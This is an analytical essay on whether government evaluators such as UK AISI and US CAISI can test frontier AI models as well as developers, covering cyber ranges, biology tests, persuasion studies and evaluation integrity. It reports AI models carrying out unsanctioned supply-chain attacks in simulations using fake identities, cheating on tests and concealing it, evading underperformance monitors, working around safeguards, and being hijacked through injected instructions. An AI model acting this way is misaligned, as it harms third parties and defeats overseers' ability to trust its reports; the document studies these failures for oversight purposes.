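Suppose the model in the worked example contributes to a billion-dollar attack. The regulator can say that it only set the limit, the developer that its model scored below the capability threshold, and the testers that they ran the range correctly. All three could be telling the truth, and nobody would be responsible for the wrong guess about how much risk the score implied.

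Developers already get some outside help with safety that comes without assurances. AISI doesn't vouch for its feedback to companies, and METR (2025) wrote that it did not believe its template for safety frameworks "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A developer could use both the feedback and the template and still have nobody outside the company willing to vouch for the result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a related complaint, that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

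Critics, who fear self-regulation, can add that voluntary standards tend to follow what companies already do. NIST based its benchmark draft partly on the American centre's experience of evaluating models with leading US AI organisations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry's own guide to testing for dangerous abilities, is presented as a snapshot of emerging practice. By July 2026, the US government was negotiating voluntary release standards with companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). In October, the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, largely welcomed the commitment as a path towards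 a standard for self-regulation.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, concludes that developers' emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. A standard that copied these practices could give their weaknesses official approval.

Defenders of a divided system can reply that governments and developers can split the work without splitting the responsibility. Under the stronger versions that Koessler and colleagues describe, a developer would have to show the regulator how it reached its risk estimate, and the regulator could check the reasoning or produce its own estimate. If the risk exceeded the limit, the regulator might be able to veto the release. The developer would then be responsible for its evidence and the regulator for accepting it, including the doubtful step of estimating real attacks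 from a test score.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy plan, would give the state a larger role than Koessler and colleagues do, letting it choose the safeguards as well as the acceptable danger. Government agencies would set hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards, much as the US does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. In Europe, the code names four risks and companies write their own tiers, but the AI Office can already order a developer to reduce a risk.

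Companies have done much of the testing so far, so a first standard that ignored their experience would probably be a bad one, which also partly answers the complaint about standards. Much of the guidance covers matters such as how to run a benchmark or report a result, where a company's commercial interests rarely conflict with good practice. Those interests conflict with good practice far more often over how much risk is acceptable, and none of the voluntary guidance from NIST, AISI or the network sets a limit on that.

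These replies work only if someone has the power to enforce the division of work. AISI is not seeking that power, and the American centre's agreements with developers are voluntary. Without enforcement, a developer can treat the government's risk limit as advice, decide for itself how much risk a test score represents, and release the model.

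## Can governments build tests as good as the developers' own?

To enforce a risk limit, a government needs tests good enough to show when a model has exceeded it. AISI's cyber tests are the best evidence on whether a government can build such tests. AISI has run cyber tests since 2023, and in late 2026 it tried its hardest one on two models that OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattack, so the government and OpenAI have evidence about the same models.

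### How AISI builds a cyber test

After AISI maps how an attack could happen, experts write tasks that each test one skill the attack would require. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to reach a hidden string of text. Grading is easy because the model either produces the string or doesn't.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 cyber tasks at four levels. The lowest level suits someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The next three are apprentice (one to three years of security experience), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (at least ten years).

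AISI measures how hard a task is by timing human experts doing it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives these times for over a third of its tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. AISI uses the times to express a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

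AISI also has to decide how much computing a model can use on each task, since a model that can try for longer solves more tasks. When it measures time horizons, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task. This cap keeps results comparable across models but understates what they can do.

A test can underestimate a model's ability if it uses a basic scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which reviews two years of testing, describes how staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model and raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. Developers probably have an advantage in this work. AISI often can't fine-tune the models it tests and doesn't always build a special scaffold, so it warns that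 it may underestimate their full ability.

Finally, AISI runs each task several times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the Trends Report it usually made ten attempts. It worked out each task's success rate and then calculated how uncertain the average was:

standard error = standard deviation of the tasks' success rates / √(number of tasks)

Under this formula, a small set of tasks gives an uncertain score no matter how many times AISI repeats them. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons with older models are at expert level. If a model always solved four of those eight and always failed the other four, its score would be 50% with a standard error of about 19 points.

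Small gaps between models' scores mean little. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These scores, and those of two other models reported there, are all consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If AISI tested them that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more of its 105 attempts than Mythos did. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had earlier put Mythos at 73%, ahead of GPT-5.5's score.

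### Running out of hard tasks

By May 2026, the best models did so well on the suite that it could barely show how much better the next ones were. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six on every attempt despite the cap on tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the cap.

This also made it harder to measure the pace of progress. In February, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results marked a new trend. The February estimate still looks sound, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate tests of software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

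Tests from outside government have the same problem. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's. On many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5, scores were close to the maximum. Other benchmarks had faults. ExploitGym is a set of 898 real software flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them could be fully exploited in the test's default setting.

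Epoch AI calculated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and AISI's cyber ranges were among the few tests on which Mythos made a big jump. This is outside evidence of the quality of AISI's work, because the ranges could still distinguish between strong models when several other tests no longer could.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real intruder has to complete many steps in the right order, and tests of single skills don't measure whether a model can do that. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. AISI counts the steps each model completes, so it can see progress even in models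 that never finish.

In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 runs.

Neither model completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI itself noted that this was weak evidence about whether Mythos could attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range.

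AISI later received a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be due to chance, since two sets of ten runs by an unchanged model with a 45% success rate would differ by three or more about one time in four. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement much more likely.

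According to Epoch AI, the two versions also confused some commentators, who thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 partly because testers had run some benchmarks on the earlier version, while Anthropic had given its partners the stronger one. A government's test result applies only to the version the developer supplies, however good the test is.

OpenAI has more ranges, 15 according to Epoch AI, but it scores them more generously, counting a range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos first did on The Last Ones, would almost certainly pass, because the chance of 16 failures in a row is about 0.3%. OpenAI's rule makes sense for detecting danger, since an attacker may need only one success. AISI's averages are better for tracking improvement, because they can show a model going from occasional to reliable success.

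AISI also uses The Last Ones to compare different companies' models. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. On the single-skill tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. AISI trusts the range result less because it has few ranges and because it can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. A full-length run cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

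### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It then built several harder ones. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of its defences. OpenAI could also have hired SpecterOps, but a company would find it harder to arrange a review by the state's own cyber specialists.

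The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Its protections include encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that guards each machine against attack. The builders planted a chain of weaknesses for models to find in The Last Ones, but none in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this was to test whether a model could discover a way in for itself.

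AISI told each model only its objective, which was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in September, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

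| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not completed | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not completed | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Twelve runs are enough for a fairly firm conclusion if all of them succeed, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

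The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. Zero Energy revealed this kind of ability, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

However, Zero Energy quickly became less useful for measuring models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI can still use it to check whether another company's model has caught up with Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other companies' models. But the range can't show how much better the next model is than GPT-6.2 Astra, except in speed and cost.

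One of OpenAI's tests also became too easy for Astra, but the company could build a replacement from recently disclosed flaws. New flaws in real software appear all the time, whereas someone has to design and secure a new network. AISI could use recent flaws too, but to test attacks on whole networks it will probably need to keep several harder ranges in preparation.

Building the range in advance let AISI test quickly. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November and finished shortly before OpenAI launched the model.

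### What Zero Energy leaves out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The more serious limits concern the network.

Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. A real security team might have noticed something during a 15-hour attack. In April, AISI had said that it planned ranges with real-time incident response, which Zero Energy doesn't yet include.

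AISI also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines. Most real organisations rely on cloud services, have users who make mistakes, and keep old systems in use. Some of these differences would help an attacker and others would hinder one, so it's hard to say whether Zero Energy was easier to attack than a typical company.

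A misconfigured router in the range also gave the models an advantage AISI had not intended, letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result probably overstates how easily they could have broken in from outside. The error matters less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. Rerunning the range with the error corrected would show how much it helped.

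To its credit, AISI disclosed the error, but the error had gone undetected through five months of work and an outside design review. Developers make this sort of mistake too. OpenAI's biology test gave away information through a variable name, and OpenAI noticed only when it read the transcripts.

Other limits mean the result may understate the danger. According to Zorz, AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' performance.

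### Two kinds of evidence for "Critical"

A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by developing zero-day exploits or by carrying out a new attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI and AISI mostly tested different abilities. OpenAI's experiments with a browser and an operating system bear mainly on the first, while Zero Energy comes closer to testing the second.

The case doesn't match the threshold perfectly. The models had only an objective to work from and devised new techniques, as the threshold requires. But they began with access to the network, and the router error let them skip a stage, so they didn't quite carry out the attack from start to finish. Whether the target was "hardened" is also debatable, because no one was defending it and some standard protections were off.

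OpenAI's evidence has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its experts tested Astra on real products, so the results don't depend on how realistic a simulation was. But a flaw in a browser is only one part of an attack on a company. Together, the two sets of results support the rating better than either does alone.

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The range also separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, as OpenAI had. This agreement is unlikely to be luck, because the range had a different design and its builders had no product to sell.

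Still, AISI published its results three months after OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra's rating, so it knew what the company had concluded. It also confirmed a strict rating, while developers have more reason to rate their models too leniently. A government test would be most valuable if it showed that a model was over a threshold when its developer had said it wasn't. And because OpenAI wrote the threshold, AISI's support is evidence that a government can build the test and help judge the result, but little evidence that a government would set a better threshold.

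The security company Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but it may mean something different by "hardened". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

In Irregular's simpler challenges, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol look almost equal on simulated network attacks, scoring 100% and 94%, but Zero Energy showed a huge difference between them. On evading detection, Irregular scored Astra at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, which is a good reason not to assume that Astra would do as well against a network with an alert security team.

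### Biology and chemistry

Biological and chemical dangers are harder to test for, because the harm would happen in a laboratory while the model mostly produces text. AISI uses several kinds of test. The results in the Trends Report cover models released up to October 2025, and current models are probably much more capable than those.

The simplest tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than those experts, or roughly 61%.

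Someone can know a lot of biology and still be unable to plan an experiment, so AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. An AI grader scores each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means it lacks something essential. AISI checked the scores by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, but they still struggled to design plasmids, which are rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

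To measure uplift, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, a virology procedure, using either frontier models or only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI also reports that novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better, but the more determined novices may have both used it more and worked harder.

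OpenAI and AISI have both tested whether models could work out why an experiment had failed, and their results seem at first to conflict. AISI found that every frontier model it tested beat human experts, and that the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44% in biology. In OpenAI's test, described in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), no model reached the company's expert threshold.

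The difference comes mostly from how OpenAI and AISI built their tests. OpenAI had scientists write down a total of 52 procedures they had personally used and invent three mistakes for each. Much of the knowledge needed to spot those mistakes isn't published, so a model couldn't rely on what it had read. Twelve other experts then answered the questions, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th percentile, which was only 36.4%. OpenAI therefore probably asked harder questions than AISI, and it compared models with an unusually good expert rather than a typical one.

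Both approaches are reasonable. OpenAI's is better at excluding memorised answers, while AISI's includes questions with photographs, such as a picture of a petri dish, which resemble what a confused novice would ask. Models first beat experts on the photograph questions in mid-2025. But models had overtaken experts in AISI's results and still trailed them in OpenAI's, so a minister's view of whether they had caught up would depend on which results the minister saw. The choice of questions and baseline mattered more here than whether a company or a government ran the test.

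AISI's staff also found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. The developers had presumably tested their own safeguards, so AISI's testers could at least find weaknesses that the companies had missed or left unfixed.

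The report's results on self-replication are harder to interpret. AISI wrote 20 tasks that a model might have to do to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of them, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did better at the early stages than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, and no one has a real case of self-replication to compare them with.

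### A blind comparison

AISI and OpenAI could find out whose tests are better by evaluating the same models without seeing each other's results. They would need the same version of each model, with the same safeguards turned off and the same computing budget. Each would write down beforehand which scores would put a model over the threshold, then give its verdict to a third party.

One model wouldn't be enough, because two testers who flipped coins would agree on it half the time. They would agree on six models in a row only one time in 64. Several of the models should be close to the threshold, since almost any test can distinguish Astra from a model that can barely hack.

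If the verdicts differed, the third party could run each set of tests with each organisation's scaffold. If the model scored higher on AISI's range with OpenAI's scaffold than with AISI's own, that would mean OpenAI was better at drawing out the model's ability. If the scaffold made no difference, the tests would be the likely cause of the differing verdicts. The third party would have to keep both sets of tests secret.

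Other researchers would also need a way to check the results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers cyber ranges that anyone can run, with real web vulnerabilities and networks that resemble a company's. Because the ranges are public, their contents could enter a model's training data, so they would work better as a common reference than as a replacement for private tests.

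Even if AISI and OpenAI agreed on every model, both could be wrong about real attacks. Many companies pay security firms to try to break into their networks, and AISI said in April that it would track how well these attempts work when they use AI. If AISI's ranges were better than OpenAI's benchmarks at predicting which models succeed in these attempts, the government would have the better test.

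## Do government tests find risks that developers' categories leave out?

Four sources of evidence help show whether governments notice dangers that companies ignore: AISI's experiments on persuasion, its simulations of how OpenAI's Astra behaves when a task goes badly, its count of how often models cheat in tests, and American assessments of Chinese models. Cyber tests can't show this, however good they are, because AISI and OpenAI both test for cyberattacks.

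A company may test for risks that its safety framework leaves out, because the framework covers only the harms that trigger the company's strongest protections. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra on self-harm, emotional reliance on chatbots, health advice and teenagers' access to age-restricted goods, none of which is a Tracked Category in its framework. A government test therefore adds most when it finds a harm that the developer hasn't tested for. A different result on a harm that the developer has already tested for is also useful, but less so.

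### Persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it

On December 4, 2025, *Science* published AISI's study of how persuasive conversational AI can be. AISI used large-scale experiments to investigate what makes one model, or one way of using a model, more convincing than another.

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Leading developers therefore disagreed about whether to track the harm AISI was studying.

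The study shows that researchers can run controlled tests of persuasion, but not that OpenAI was wrong to drop it. OpenAI's framework counts harm in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so the company could accept everything AISI found and still leave persuasion out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot changes the vote of 1 in 50 people who discuss an election with it. If 100,000 people did so, it would change 2,000 votes, enough to decide a close local race but not most national ones. An experiment can measure the share of people who change their vote, but it can't easily measure how many voters would choose to talk politics with a campaign's chatbot, or whether the other side's chatbot would win back most of the voters who switched.

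More experiments could produce the measurable tiers for manipulation that OpenAI's second list lacks, but they won't settle whether swinging an election belongs on the same list as causing a pandemic.

AISI has continued to study how models affect people's beliefs. Its "Human Influence" work includes a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and another of how the wording of a question affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June 2026, it released a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. This work is the strongest evidence that a government evaluator will study harms outside the companies' main categories. However, none of it required secret knowledge, so a university could have done it too.

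### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI's simulations of Astra grew out of real incidents. In the cyber tests that led AISI to pause its riskiest work in August 2026, the models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet, which AISI saw as a possible contributing cause.

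AISI then built a test to see whether Astra would do the same. It gave the model a hard cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated every response from Astra's tools, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

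Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It typically wrote malicious code for an outside open-source project, then created fake identities to submit it for human review. Sometimes it made harmless contributions first to gain trust, or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. In some runs, it argued against security reviews that had identified the problem.

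The two published rates for this behaviour differ. OpenAI's safety document, published on September 3, gives 12% (60 of 499 runs). *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports the higher figure, from the technical report that AISI published on September 28. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI's document came out, so the rates may come from different sets of runs. Neither rate estimates how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because AISI chose situations that might provoke an attack.

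Clearer instructions helped a great deal. When AISI explicitly ruled out internet access, the 60 cases fell to 2 in 500. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. A company using Astra for security work could reduce the danger with little effort by writing better instructions, but 4 in 49 is still a high rate for an act that would be a crime if a person did it to a real project.

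OpenAI's own tests of Astra's conduct had given a much more favourable picture.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions from a simulated message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
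| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in a simulated cyber test | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every test except AISI's, where it completed attacks more than four times as often. Someone who read only OpenAI's results would reasonably have concluded that the newer model was safer to leave unsupervised on a hard cyber task. OpenAI included AISI's findings in its safety document. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding's post on the blog of the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI left them out of its launch announcement.

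### Why the results differ

Vague limits probably explain part of the difference. Two of OpenAI's tests begin just after the model has received a refusal or a warning, whereas AISI left Astra to infer that outside projects were off limits. On the runs most likely to provoke an attack, Astra's written reasoning always covered the scope of the task, but the model often went ahead anyway.

Transformer quotes a less reassuring explanation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He was not encouraged that particular kinds of misbehaviour had dropped to almost zero, which looked to him like "whack-a-mole / papering over specific problems". In his view, OpenAI had trained away the failures it knew about but left the underlying tendency in place. OpenAI replied in effect that it built several of the tests after training, and that it created no training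 exercises to match the planted-target test. AISI's result fits Greenblatt's explanation but doesn't prove it, because Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol and may complete attacks that the older model would start and abandon.

Astra may also have known that the test was simulated. It often considered whether it was in a simulation and sometimes spotted genuine inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a fake, the result is much weaker evidence about real projects. AISI responds that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting against real targets. The same doubt applies to the favourable results. In Apollo's tests at the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in its reasoning in about half of the samples, and Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial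 evidence either way.

According to OpenAI's summary of AISI's work, Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time, and in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. According to Constantin, the automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as a yes. Few people would think that reply allowed them to invent identities and slip malicious code into a stranger's software, though the test could be called unfair because a person might also read the reply as permission to continue.

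OpenAI had already considered the kind of harm that AISI found. It requires its safeguards for models at the Critical cyber level to cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by people. AISI contributed a situation in which Astra failed and its predecessor mostly didn't, which is arguably more useful to a developer than another risk category.

### Can anyone trust the scores?

In July 2026, AISI reported on cheating by models, a problem that affects tests in every category. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. In a capture-the-flag test, a model might search the internet for the answer, attack the computer that hosts the test, or probe the scoring software until it reveals the flag.

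Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and flag any attempts. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases they had found by hand. It may still miss some attempts, so AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos probably isn't. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and thinks how a company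 trains its models matters a good deal.

Cheating at rates like these could badly distort a score. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of its tasks and, in another 12% of runs, cheats successfully and undetected on tasks it would otherwise have failed. It would score 52%. That is close to the worst case, since many attempts to cheat fail, but even a few successes can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 seems to have beaten Mythos on AISI's expert cyber tasks by about three attempts in 105, so three undetected cheats would have erased its lead.

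AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no model succeeded in them by cheating. But readers have to trust that the staff caught everything, and both questioning the models and reading their reasoning are unreliable ways to detect cheating. When AISI asked, models did not reliably report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it controls how much it writes.

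Checking therefore takes a lot of human time, which testers rarely have before a release. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A faulty test can also turn cheating into a security problem. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

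Scores can also be too low. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could evade monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. This matters more for safety than cheating does, because an inflated cyber score might lead a company to build safeguards it doesn't need yet, while a deflated one could lead it to release a dangerous model without them. A low score should therefore reassure people only if testers have also checked for deliberate underperformance.

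Others had reported cheating in frontier models more than a year before AISI did, and CAISI had built a tool to search its old transcripts for it. AISI contributed by using one method to measure the problem in models from two rival companies. A developer that relies on test scores to apply its thresholds has good reason to adopt something similar.

### What the US tests of Chinese models add

The American centre, CAISI, fills a more obvious gap when it assesses Chinese models, because their developers may publish nothing about danger. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared CAISI's results with Z.ai's own. Z.ai had reported no results for cyberattack, safeguards or agent hijacking.

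| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hard capture-the-flag tasks) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

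GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models on science questions but fell well behind on attacks and on CAISI's private programming test. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have been in its training data. An independent tester is useful because a developer has good reason to choose benchmarks on which its model does well.

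In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks with no stated bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. These results understate the danger, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals.

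CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. It combined those three routes with four malicious tasks, then picked the most effective of 31 public attacks against each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Against an automated attacker that kept improving its attempts, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

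Companies as well as governments test for hijacking, although none of the three company frameworks compared earlier has a category for it. Companies usually call it "prompt injection". OpenAI reported such tests for Astra, including one by the security company Gray Swan that drew on 1,810 attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

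Political censorship would be a better example, since none of those three company lists includes it. NIST directs the centre to look for foreign influence in rivals' systems, which could reasonably cover a model that repeats a government's line on its own history. But the GLM-5.2 assessment, one of the centre's main assessments of 2026, has sections on general ability, cyberattack, agent security and safeguards, and none on censorship.

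The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was narrower still, covering only cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on July 23, a week after the model's release. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only a selection of cyber tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

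That single success matters because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model four days later. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the earlier assessment and 24% in this one, so differences of two or three points between such reports may come from the set-up, but Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that.

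Comparing a model with its American rivals gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, which a company's tests of its own models can't do. Washington may also put such comparisons to political use. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro had about the same cyber ability as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. A hospital would need a different plan for fixing its systems if it had five months instead of ten. AISI warned that the gap might widen, because open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

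### What the companies found first

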